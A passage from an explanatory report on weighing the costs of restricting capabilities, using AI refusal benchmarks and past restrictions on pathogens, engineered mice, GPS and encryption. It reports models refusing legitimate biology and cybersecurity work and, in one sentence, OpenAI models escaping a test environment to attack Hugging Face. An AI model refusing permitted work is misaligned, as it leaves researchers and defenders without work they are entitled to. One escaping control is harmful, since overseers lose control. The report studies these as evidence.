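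This makes a small survey of users misleading. Suppose one project in 100 produces $1 billion of benefit and the other 99 produce $1 million each, for an average of about $11 million. An analyst who follows 20 projects has an 82% chance of missing the big success, and would then estimate the average at $1 million. If the sample includes the big success, the estimate is about $51 million, nearly five times the true figure. The analyst would need to follow about 300 projects to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one big success.

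It is usually better to estimate ordinary gains from the sample and add the windfalls separately, using the past frequency and size of large successes in the field. The frequency and size will be rough estimates, but readers can see how much of the total depends on them.

### Tracing what people did with AlphaFold

Another approach is to look at what happened after a developer made a similar tool freely available. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, is a useful case. DeepMind published the code in July 2021, and a year later a public database offered predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

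Researchers can trace AlphaFold 2's effects by comparing laboratories that adopted it with similar ones that did not, before and after its release, and following their publications into patents and clinical research. The Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, did this in an analysis that Google DeepMind publicised in 2025. It found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. This is a large effect, but early adopters may have had more money or computing skill than the comparison laboratories. Converting a count of protein structures into lives or dollars also takes several more steps.

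Without DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 2, scientists would still have had a close substitute. On the same day, a team led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, an open model that was nearly as accurate. This reduces the marginal effect of DeepMind's release. However, the Washington team had borrowed ideas from a talk DeepMind gave in late 2020, so the substitute was partly a benefit of DeepMind's openness.

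AlphaFold 3 could provide a cleaner comparison. DeepMind described it in May 2024 but withheld the code for six months, partly to protect the drug-discovery business of its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Scientists could meanwhile use a website, but it limited the number of predictions and did not let them test most potential drugs. If the restriction slowed research, the delay should be larger in work on potential drugs than in work the website allowed. But the results would be for a tool that predicts structures, and a model that helps plan experiments may save more or less time.

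### How often models refuse legitimate work

Restrictions also hinder work already under way, and this harm is easier to measure than the value of future discoveries. Estimates can start with the false-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests in sets of three. Each set applied one task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates cover all three kinds of request, so they don't measure only false refusals, but even the riskiest kind included tasks with defensive uses, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin.

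Models that refused more often were not reliably better at separating risky requests from harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best at separating them but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on this measure than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests.

Two benchmarks from July 2026 give different impressions of how often models refuse legitimate biology work. *BioTIER* (2026) found that most of 52 models answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests models on longer tasks using software tools, found significant refusal rates on routine research, with large differences between providers. The models also missed many concealed threats, because a suspicious word can trigger a refusal while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file goes unnoticed. Professional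 users may therefore face many more refusals than students, and some of those refusals do not improve safety.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of those for system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker can use them. They refused none of the requests to analyse logs.

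Students who said they had permission were refused more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed these statements from the same tasks, the refusal rate dropped to 13.7%. The three models date from 2024, so these percentages may not apply to current systems.

### From refusals to costs

The cost of a refusal depends on what the user does next. Suppose users in a field receive 10,000 wrongful refusals a year. In 80% of cases, the user rephrases the request or switches to another tool and loses 15 minutes, which at $80 an hour costs $160,000 a year. In 15% of cases, the user accepts an answer worth $50 less, which adds $75,000. In the other 5%, the user abandons a task worth $2,000, which adds $1 million. The 5% of refusals that lead to abandoned tasks therefore account for 81% of the $1.235 million total.

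Developers can see in their logs how often users rephrase blocked requests or leave. To find out what users lose, a developer could relax a classifier for a random half of its verified users and compare how much work each half finishes. The developer would also need to survey potential users, because the logs omit people who have stopped asking. These methods would not reliably detect the rare abandoned project that would have produced a very large benefit.

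Refusals can disrupt automated work more than work done by a person. Weidener and colleagues point out that when one model runs a chain of protein-design programs, a refusal at any step ends the whole job. A person might rephrase the request, but an automated system may have no way to do so.

Some developers reduce the loss by sending blocked requests to a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to the less capable Opus 5. According to Anthropic, waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology queries sent to Opus 5 by about 85%, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. If most of the lost value lay in professional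 work, the update may have recovered much less than 85% of it.

The loss from a refusal also depends on how well a weaker model can answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. Together they scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but counting the refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56%. Treating every refusal as a complete failure can therefore greatly overstate the loss to users. The same change reduced the overall score across many subjects only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average can hide a large loss in one field.

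### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use commercial AI models to investigate a break-in. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, though Hugging Face did not know this at the time. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

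Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems. The harm from the commercial models' refusals was therefore any time Hugging Face lost before switching, plus any difference in quality between GLM-5.2 and the models that refused. Hugging Face gives no figure for either.

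The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate defensive work, but it can't show how often this happens or how many attackers the same safeguards stopped. Hugging Face also had the equipment and expertise to run a large model itself, so a small hospital in the same position might have lost much more time. The company also benefits from this account, because its business depends on open models and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed policies that would restrict them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Its own disclosure is more restrained and describes the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

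Getting approval before an attack could avoid some of this loss. Under the October 2026 terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals can apply for looser restrictions on work such as analysing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so a company that applied on the first day could still have been waiting when the attack ended. Anthropic warns that even approved users may have some permitted work refused, so they would still need a tested substitute ready.

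## What happened when past restrictions were imposed or lifted

Nobody can rerun the break-in at Hugging Face without the safeguards to see how much they hindered the defenders and which attackers they stopped elsewhere. Some older restrictions come closer to allowing that comparison, because they applied to one pathogen, mouse or gene but not to a similar one. Economists call this a natural experiment.

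### How the comparison works

Suppose a new rule restricts research on one bacterium, and the number of papers about it falls from 100 a year to 90, while papers on a similar, unrestricted bacterium rise from 200 to 240. If the restricted field would also have grown by 20% without the rule, it would have reached 120 papers a year, so the rule reduced output by 30 papers a year, or a quarter. Looking only at the restricted field would give a reduction of 10. Comparing the two fields this way, a method called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both equally, such as a general rise in research budgets.

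The estimate will be wrong if something besides the rule affects only the restricted field at the same time. It will also be wrong if scientists respond to the rule by moving to the comparison field, because their papers then count twice, as a loss in one field and as growth in the other. Researchers can partly check for the first problem by testing whether the two fields followed similar trends before the rule.

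### The US select-agent rules

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone from a supplier of microbes. He had opened his account by faxing false information on fake letterhead. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria. Congress responded in 1996 with rules on transferring the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, new laws also required laboratories to register any select agents they held and the government to vet everyone with access to them.

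Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on two select agents with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers published per million dollars of funding. The last two columns of the table follow from those figures.

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall | Fall beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
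| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | |

If anthrax research had declined in the same proportion as *Klebsiella* research, a million dollars would still have produced about 11 papers (17 × 17/26), 3.7 times the 3 it actually produced. For Ebola, the expected number was about 9 and the actual number 6.

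The Ebola result depends on the method of comparison. Ebola research lost 8 papers per million dollars and *Klebsiella* research lost 9, so an analyst who subtracted instead of dividing would conclude that the rules did Ebola research no harm. Dividing makes more sense when fields start at different levels, but the choice shouldn't decide whether there is an effect. The anthrax result holds under either calculation, although rounding matters for a number as small as 3. If the true figure was between 2.5 and 3.5, the fall beyond the control was between 3.2-fold and 4.4-fold.

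The rules used up time and money. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that laboratories had diverted research money to guards, security cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said that getting clearance for a top-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998, but newcomers in 2010 waited six to nine months.

But along with the rules, the 2001 attacks brought a surge of funding for work on anthrax and Ebola, and *Klebsiella* had no comparable surge. According to the National Academies, one federal programme begun in 2003 supported nearly 500 lead investigators, most of them new to biodefence. Laboratories were also under construction, and six more at the highest safety level were still being planned or built in 2011, according to the National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*.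 Funding for new teams and unfinished laboratories takes years to produce papers.

Morse adds that Dias and colleagues did not account for changes in the kind of research being done. Testing a vaccine on infected monkeys costs far more per paper than studying a bacterium in a dish. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) also describes reasons unrelated to the law why work in the most secure laboratories is slow. Researchers wear inflated suits and at least two layers of gloves, and in most facilities a tissue sample must sit in formalin for 21 days before it can leave. Morse also mentions that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, but this should have affected *Klebsiella* research too, so the control probably removes most of the effect. Since the other changes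 all raised the cost per paper, 3.7 is probably closer to an upper limit on the effect of the rules than to a best estimate.

The yearly number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly after 2002, and new scientists entered the field, though many soon left. The rules seem to have made research more expensive while the government was paying for much more of it. A restriction might have reduced the number of papers in a field whose budget was not rising.

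Counting papers per dollar also leaves out some of the losses. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed people affected by the rules and heard of institutions that had cut visiting-scientist programmes or given up select-agent work altogether. They found little or no quantitative data on such indirect effects. Direct costs are easier to estimate, though not precisely. According to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*, when the government published its revised rule, it expected each of more than 1,500 institutions to spend between $23,400 and $730,400 on compliance in the following year. That puts the total between about $35 million and $1.1 billion.

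The benefit of the rules is harder still to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. This doesn't show that the rules prevented theft, because theft was rare before them too and there is no comparison group. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at an army laboratory for 30 years, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, so a rule that keeps out strangers would not have stopped him. A determined person with some training can also collect many select agents from nature instead of getting them from a laboratory.

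An analyst can still calculate how much good the rules would have to do to justify their cost. Suppose the government spends $100 million a year on anthrax research, which produces 300 papers, and the rules cause the whole 3.7-fold fall in papers per dollar. Without the rules, the same papers would have cost about $27 million, so the rules cost $73 million a year. If a life is worth $10 million, the rules break even by preventing about seven deaths a year, or by reducing the yearly chance of an attack that kills 73,000 people by 1 in 10,000. Nobody could use an incident log to confirm or rule out such a small change in the chance of an attack.

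### Mice, genes and patents

Studies of access to research tools have cleaner designs. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of engineering mice. Academics who wanted to use these mice needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to drop most of these conditions, and researchers then needed only a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Mice made by other methods, mainly the "knock-out" method, did not become easier to get.

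*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) linked 2,171 engineered or naturally mutated mice to the papers that first described them. Researchers who use one of these mice normally cite its paper, so citations show roughly how much work each mouse supports. The agreements covered 130 of the mice. The study compared each mouse's citations before and after the agreements, adjusting for the paper's age and the calendar year, and allowed two years for new work to be published.

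In this 2009 draft, citations to the affected mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% later. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users was too small to distinguish from chance. Before the agreements, citations to the affected mice had followed the same path as citations to knock-out mice, which supports the comparison.

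DuPont's conditions therefore seem to have mostly kept out newcomers, who had no results yet to justify the cost of a licence. The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), also found more varied research after the agreements and no fall in the creation of new mice, so cheaper access did not discourage the inventors. However, some laboratories may have switched from knock-out mice to the newly available ones, so total research may have grown by less than the 30% increase in the use of these mice.

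Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the restrictions that the company Celera placed on its gene data when it raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera charged companies for the data and limited how others could share them, but its control over each gene ended once the public project had sequenced that gene, which took at most two years. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start and found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The gap persisted after the data became free, perhaps because scientists had already built their work around other genes.

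Sampat and Williams (2019) expected patents on genes to have a similar effect, but *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* reports no effect of any important size. Companies tended to patent genes that were already attracting more interest, so simply comparing patented genes with unpatented ones would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also compared genes whose applications went to lenient examiners with genes whose applications went to strict ones, which should otherwise be alike because applications are assigned to examiners largely by chance.

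The two results are compatible. A patent has to disclose the gene's sequence, and many academics ignore patents because owners rarely sue them, whereas Celera's terms governed access to the data themselves. A formal restriction may therefore do little harm if researchers can work around it.

### Civilian GPS

The US military added errors to the civilian GPS signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. A civilian receiver could be wrong by up to 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice, called Selective Availability, in May 2000, and the White House expected civilian positions to become up to ten times more accurate.

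The restriction had already become less useful. During the Gulf War the military switched the errors off, because it had too few military receivers and its troops were using civilian ones. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error for users with the right equipment.

*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (O'Connor et al., 2019) estimates that GPS had brought the US private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits by 2017. But this estimate compares the actual economy with one that had no GPS, whereas measuring the effect of ending Selective Availability requires a comparison with an economy that had degraded GPS. Almost half of the estimated benefits come from telecommunications, where networks use GPS as a precise clock. The decision in 2000 probably mattered most for uses such as street navigation, where an error of 100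 metres can put a driver on the wrong road. Some of those users could have bought receivers that picked up the corrections.

There is little evidence on harm. The White House, citing threat assessments, expected minimal impact on national security, partly because the military could now deny the signal in a chosen region. Terrorists have used civilian GPS since then, including the group that reached Mumbai by sea in 2008, but a boat can find a large city even with an error of 100 metres. Better accuracy matters more for armed drones, but Russian, Chinese and European satellites now provide a substitute for GPS, so the added harm was probably largest in the first years.

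### Encryption exports

For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 2000 the US government let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

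In 1998, during the political fight over the controls, a Washington think tank called the Economic Strategy Institute forecast that they would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. But a sale that an American company loses to a foreign rival is mostly a transfer when the analyst counts everyone's welfare. The gain in security for users abroad may have been more important, but sales figures do not include it.

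Investigators had warned that strong encryption would protect criminals. US courts report how often encryption defeats a wiretap. The first such cases appeared in the report for 2012, when investigators could not read the messages in four of the 3,395 wiretaps authorised. The true harm could be much larger, because investigators may not request wiretaps they expect to fail, and intelligence agencies do not publish what they can no longer read.

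Export controls on encryption did lasting harm because many web servers kept supporting the weak export keys long after anyone needed them. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) showed that an attacker who could interfere with a connection could force it to use those keys, and that 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

### Applying these results to AI

Celera's restriction reduced work by 20% to 30%. Lifting a restriction with that effect would raise work by 25% to 43%, a range that includes the 30% gain from the mouse agreements. Without better evidence, an analyst could start by assuming that lifting a restriction on an AI capability would increase the work that depends directly on it by zero to about 40%. The lower end would suit a capability with good substitutes, as with the gene patents. The mouse study also suggests looking for the gain among laboratories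 that do not yet use the AI model, which a survey of current users would miss.

This range is for research output. Welfare could change by much more or much less, because some extra papers only bring a finding forward by a few months, while a few discoveries account for most of the value. Citation counts from the first few years would barely reflect the value of a major drug.

The cases with the best data on benefits are the least useful for learning about harm. Engineered mice can't be used as weapons, so the researchers had no reason to count misuse. Governments also tend to lift security restrictions when they expect little harm, as the US did with GPS. Unlocking a capability that its developer still considers dangerous may therefore have worse results than these cases did.

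Some restrictions were also easier to reimpose than others. The US government kept the ability to degrade GPS again for years after 2000, much as a developer can restore a classifier on a hosted model. It could not recall encryption software once people abroad had copied it, and developers cannot recall open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

Finally, these records are too short to contain the worst outcomes. If lifting a restriction creates a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, yet there is a 78% chance that 25 years will pass without one. An analyst who looked only at what had happened would estimate the harm at zero. Anyone judging US rules on gain-of-function research faces the same problem, because the accident that matters most would be a pandemic.

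## How biology weighs the risks and benefits of dangerous research

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it had killed more than half the patients with confirmed infections. The researchers hoped to prevent a pandemic by helping health officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds before it reached people. Critics feared that a laboratory accident, or someone who copied the experiments, would start one.

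A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It changed its mind in March 2012, after the authors revised their papers, and both appeared in full. Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused such experiments. They resumed in January 2013, a month before the US government issued new policies for work on H5N1 and other pathogens, as Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

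In 2014 several accidents reopened the argument. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused funding for gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or enhanced properties) that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or more deadly. The pause stopped about 20 projects, though NIH later exempted several. During the pause, which lasted until December 2017, the government commissioned an assessment of the risks and benefits.

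### The Gryphon assessment

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific carried out the assessment in eight months. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarises the results. Gryphon estimated marginal effects by comparing altered strains with ordinary ones, and gain-of-function experiments with other ways of learning the same thing. It modelled accidents quantitatively, assessed misuse with a mixture of numbers and judgement, and described the benefits in words.

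The accident model multiplies the chances of a laboratory infection, a local outbreak and uncontrolled spread by the number of deaths that would follow. Gryphon interviewed laboratory staff to fill gaps in the published data, then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values.

Most of Gryphon's results are relative. It expressed the chance of an infection during laboratory work on a scale where seasonal flu equals 1. The chance was 0.10 (range 0.07 to 0.15) for pandemic flu, which laboratories handle under stricter containment, and 0.03 for SARS. Only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and a minority of those outbreaks would grow into a pandemic. A flu strain that spread as well as past pandemic strains and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural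 strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits that Gryphon examined would pose less risk than the 1918 flu virus.

Gryphon calculated how often someone would have to secretly infect a member of the public for the risk to match that from all laboratory accidents. One such attack every 50 to 200 years would be enough. An attack would be more likely than an accident to start an outbreak, because laboratories monitor and isolate their own workers. Nobody knows the true rate, but Casagrande thought such incidents had happened often enough for security to deserve as much attention as safety.

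Gryphon also asked whether the research would give attackers useful information. It counted a method as adding risk only if nobody had already published it, and by that test little of this risk remained in flu research. This is the right way to measure a marginal effect, but each publication lowers the added risk of the next one. A series of papers can therefore create a large risk even though an assessor finds little added risk in any single paper.

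To assess benefits, Gryphon collected every argument it could find for and against the research, contacted the people who made them, and interviewed specialists in vaccines, drugs and surveillance. The benefits varied with the trait researchers wanted to change.

| Trait changed in flu viruses | Effect on risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Transmissibility, in bird flu | Can greatly raise the risk of a pandemic | Helps officials decide which animal viruses to prepare for, though other data contribute more |
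| Growth in the cells or eggs used to make vaccines | Raises the chance of infecting a worker, but mainly at levels vaccine makers don't need | Uniquely critical for making enough effective vaccine |
| Resistance to antiviral drugs | Makes outbreaks worse in rich countries that stockpile the drugs | Uniquely critical for developing and approving new drugs |

The table suggests that a funder could keep much of the benefit while avoiding the largest risk, because work on vaccine growth has great value and adds little danger. But an analyst can't calculate a net benefit when the risk is a death toll and the benefit is described only as "uniquely critical". Gryphon could have given at least a rough estimate of the benefit. If a pandemic occurred every 40 years and a faster-growing vaccine strain saved 20,000 lives in each one, the strain would save an average of 500 lives a year, worth $5 billion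 a year at $10 million per life.

Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised Gryphon for concentrating on relative risks. A strain ten times as dangerous as its natural relative might be acceptable if the relative would cause a pandemic once in a billion years, but not if it would cause one every thousand years. Gryphon explained that too little is known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes to estimate absolute risks. Relative figures are still useful for choosing between two experiments that answer the same question, because the unknown baseline cancels out. But they cannot show whether either experiment is worth doing, which the government needed to know.

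### Two estimates that differ by a factor of millions

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the absolute risk that a laboratory working with a transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic. US laboratories handling select agents under the second-highest level of containment had recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of disease spread gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

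They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, which corresponds to the 0.1% chance. With a 0.01% chance, the low end would be 200 deaths.

Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that his laboratory's work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That is between 3 million and 33 million times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply.

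| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year, from accident records | Far less likely, given his laboratory's equipment, procedures and training |
| The infection spreads widely | 5% to 60%, from models | Far less likely, because the laboratory vaccinates staff and has antiviral drugs and quarantine ready |
| Yearly chance of a pandemic | 0.01% to 0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion |

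The gap therefore comes from the steps before the virus reaches the wider public. The death toll varies by a factor of 700 and is the largest source of uncertainty in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but it does not affect the disagreement about how often a pandemic would start. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used an average over many laboratories, while Fouchier described a single laboratory.

A risk estimate can be very low because it multiplies together the failure probabilities of many safeguards. If six safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all six will fail together one time in a million. But failures often have a common cause. A worker who doesn't notice a torn glove will neither take antiviral drugs nor go into quarantine, so one oversight defeats both precautions.

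Past accidents are another reason to doubt that Fouchier's figure applies to laboratories in general. Within a year of the end of the SARS epidemic in July 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and the Beijing cases led to infections outside the laboratory. In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus nearly identical to strains from around 1950 began to spread worldwide, and many virologists attribute its return to a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

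That history doesn't show that Lipsitch and Inglesby were right about the best laboratories. None of the four infections they based their estimate on involved a virus, and Fouchier's team took precautions that many of the laboratories in the records did not. The altered viruses also might not spread among people at all, and according to Casagrande, nobody can translate transmission between ferrets into a rate of spread in human cities. But even if a laboratory were 1,000 times safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, its expected toll would still be between 2 and 1,400 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, that is $20 million to $14 billion, which is more than most research grants are worth.

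### Making research pay for its risk

Farquhar and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate the value of research in advance, and proposed a way for funders to decide without a complete risk-benefit analysis. A laboratory would have to insure itself against the harm its work might do to others, or pay the state a charge equal to the expected harm. The grant's cost would include the premium or charge, and reviewers would judge, as they do now, whether the science was worth the money.

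Suppose two teams propose to answer the same question about flu. One would use a dangerous live virus at a cost of $1 million, and the other would use a harmless version at $1.5 million. Without a price on risk, the dangerous experiment looks cheaper. If its expected harm is $3 million and the other's is $100,000, the full costs are $4 million and $1.6 million, and reviewers would choose the safer one. If only the dangerous virus could answer the question, reviewers would approve the project if they thought the answer was worth at least $4 million. The team could also reduce its premium by improving its safety procedures, so it would have more reason to improve them than under a yes-or-no review.

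Insurance would also help test the competing estimates of absolute risk. At $10 million per life, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest published figure implies a premium of $20 billion a year. Fouchier's figure implies at most about $424,000 a year, even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people. An insurer who accepted Fouchier's figure could sell the cover for $1 million a year and expect a profit. If no insurer offered it at that price, that would be some evidence against his figure, though insurers may also refuse because a single claim could bankrupt them.

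The size of the possible claim is a serious problem for the proposal, because no insurer could pay for a pandemic. The law would probably have to cap liability. For a laboratory with a 1 in 25,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, full cover would cost at least $400 million a year. With liability capped at $1 billion, the premium could fall to $40,000 a year, and the laboratory would pay for only one ten-thousandth of the risk it created. The state could charge for the rest, but it would have to estimate the risk itself, without a market price to check the estimate against.

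Insurance also doesn't cover most misuse. If a stranger uses a laboratory's published method in an attack years later, a court is unlikely to hold the laboratory responsible, and investigators may never find out where the attacker learned it. A state charge could cover that risk, but again only if officials could estimate it.

The proposal could also encourage laboratories to hide accidents. Reporting a near miss may raise a laboratory's premium, so its staff have a reason to keep quiet, and insurers then lose the data they need to set prices. Basing premiums on inspections and equipment instead of reported incidents would weaken that incentive, as would heavy penalties for concealment.

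### From case-by-case review to a ban

US policy continued to rely on review. When the funding pause ended in 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a framework for reviewing experiments expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Reviewers had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work equally well. The framework covered few experiments, and HHS reviewed only a handful of projects under it.

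The Covid-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan led to broader rules in May 2024, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). According to NIH's *NOT-OD-25-061*, the rules covered both dual-use research of concern (life-science research that others could readily misapply to cause serious harm) and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch, a longtime critic of government policy, gave the rules an A minus. He found them clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

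Those rules were to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a new policy and a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH stopped accepting proposals for such research and dropped its plans to implement the 2024 rules, as NIH's *Implementation Update* explains. In June it ended support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and NIH's *NOT-OD-25-127* suspended the rest.

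The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Others involved antibodies and had no direct connection to altering a pathogen.

The replacement policy came on 20 July 2026. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

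- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

These rules apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier ones relied on lists of pathogens. If a project might produce one of the outcomes, the researcher and the university must assess its risks and benefits, and a new independent board then checks that the work would stay outside the prohibited category. The board should normally decide within 90 days. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

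The ban does not cover purely computational research, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A group led by the White House science office will monitor work that combines biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with prohibiting funding for such work.

The government argues that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, so nobody should do it anywhere. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. described this in HHS's *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as a duty to protect Americans, while NIH director Jay Bhattacharya stressed that most biomedical research brings enormous benefits and would continue. The policy contains no estimate of the deaths it would prevent or the discoveries it would delay.

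The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the categories are so broad that shutting down the research in them would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, by the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre CIDRAP, reports that ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. ASM argued in 2023 that vague definitions waste reviewers' time on harmless projects and slow progress against disease. It has an interest in the outcome because it represents many of the scientists whose work the rules restrict. However, some supporters of stricter control share its concern about wording. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thinks agencies could implement the policy in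 ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant interviewed for *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026), questioned the need for another board and asked what specific gap in the existing safeguards it would fill.

CIDRAP expected the policy to take effect in mid-November, and agencies had until 17 November to publish their guidance, though the policy also mentions a 180-day period for guidance, which would run until 16 January 2027. The guidance does not appear to have come out by the November deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for it, and there was no public sign of it by early December. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026),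 the projects NIH flagged in 2025 stay on hold until it sets its own requirements.

### The weight a ban puts on benefits

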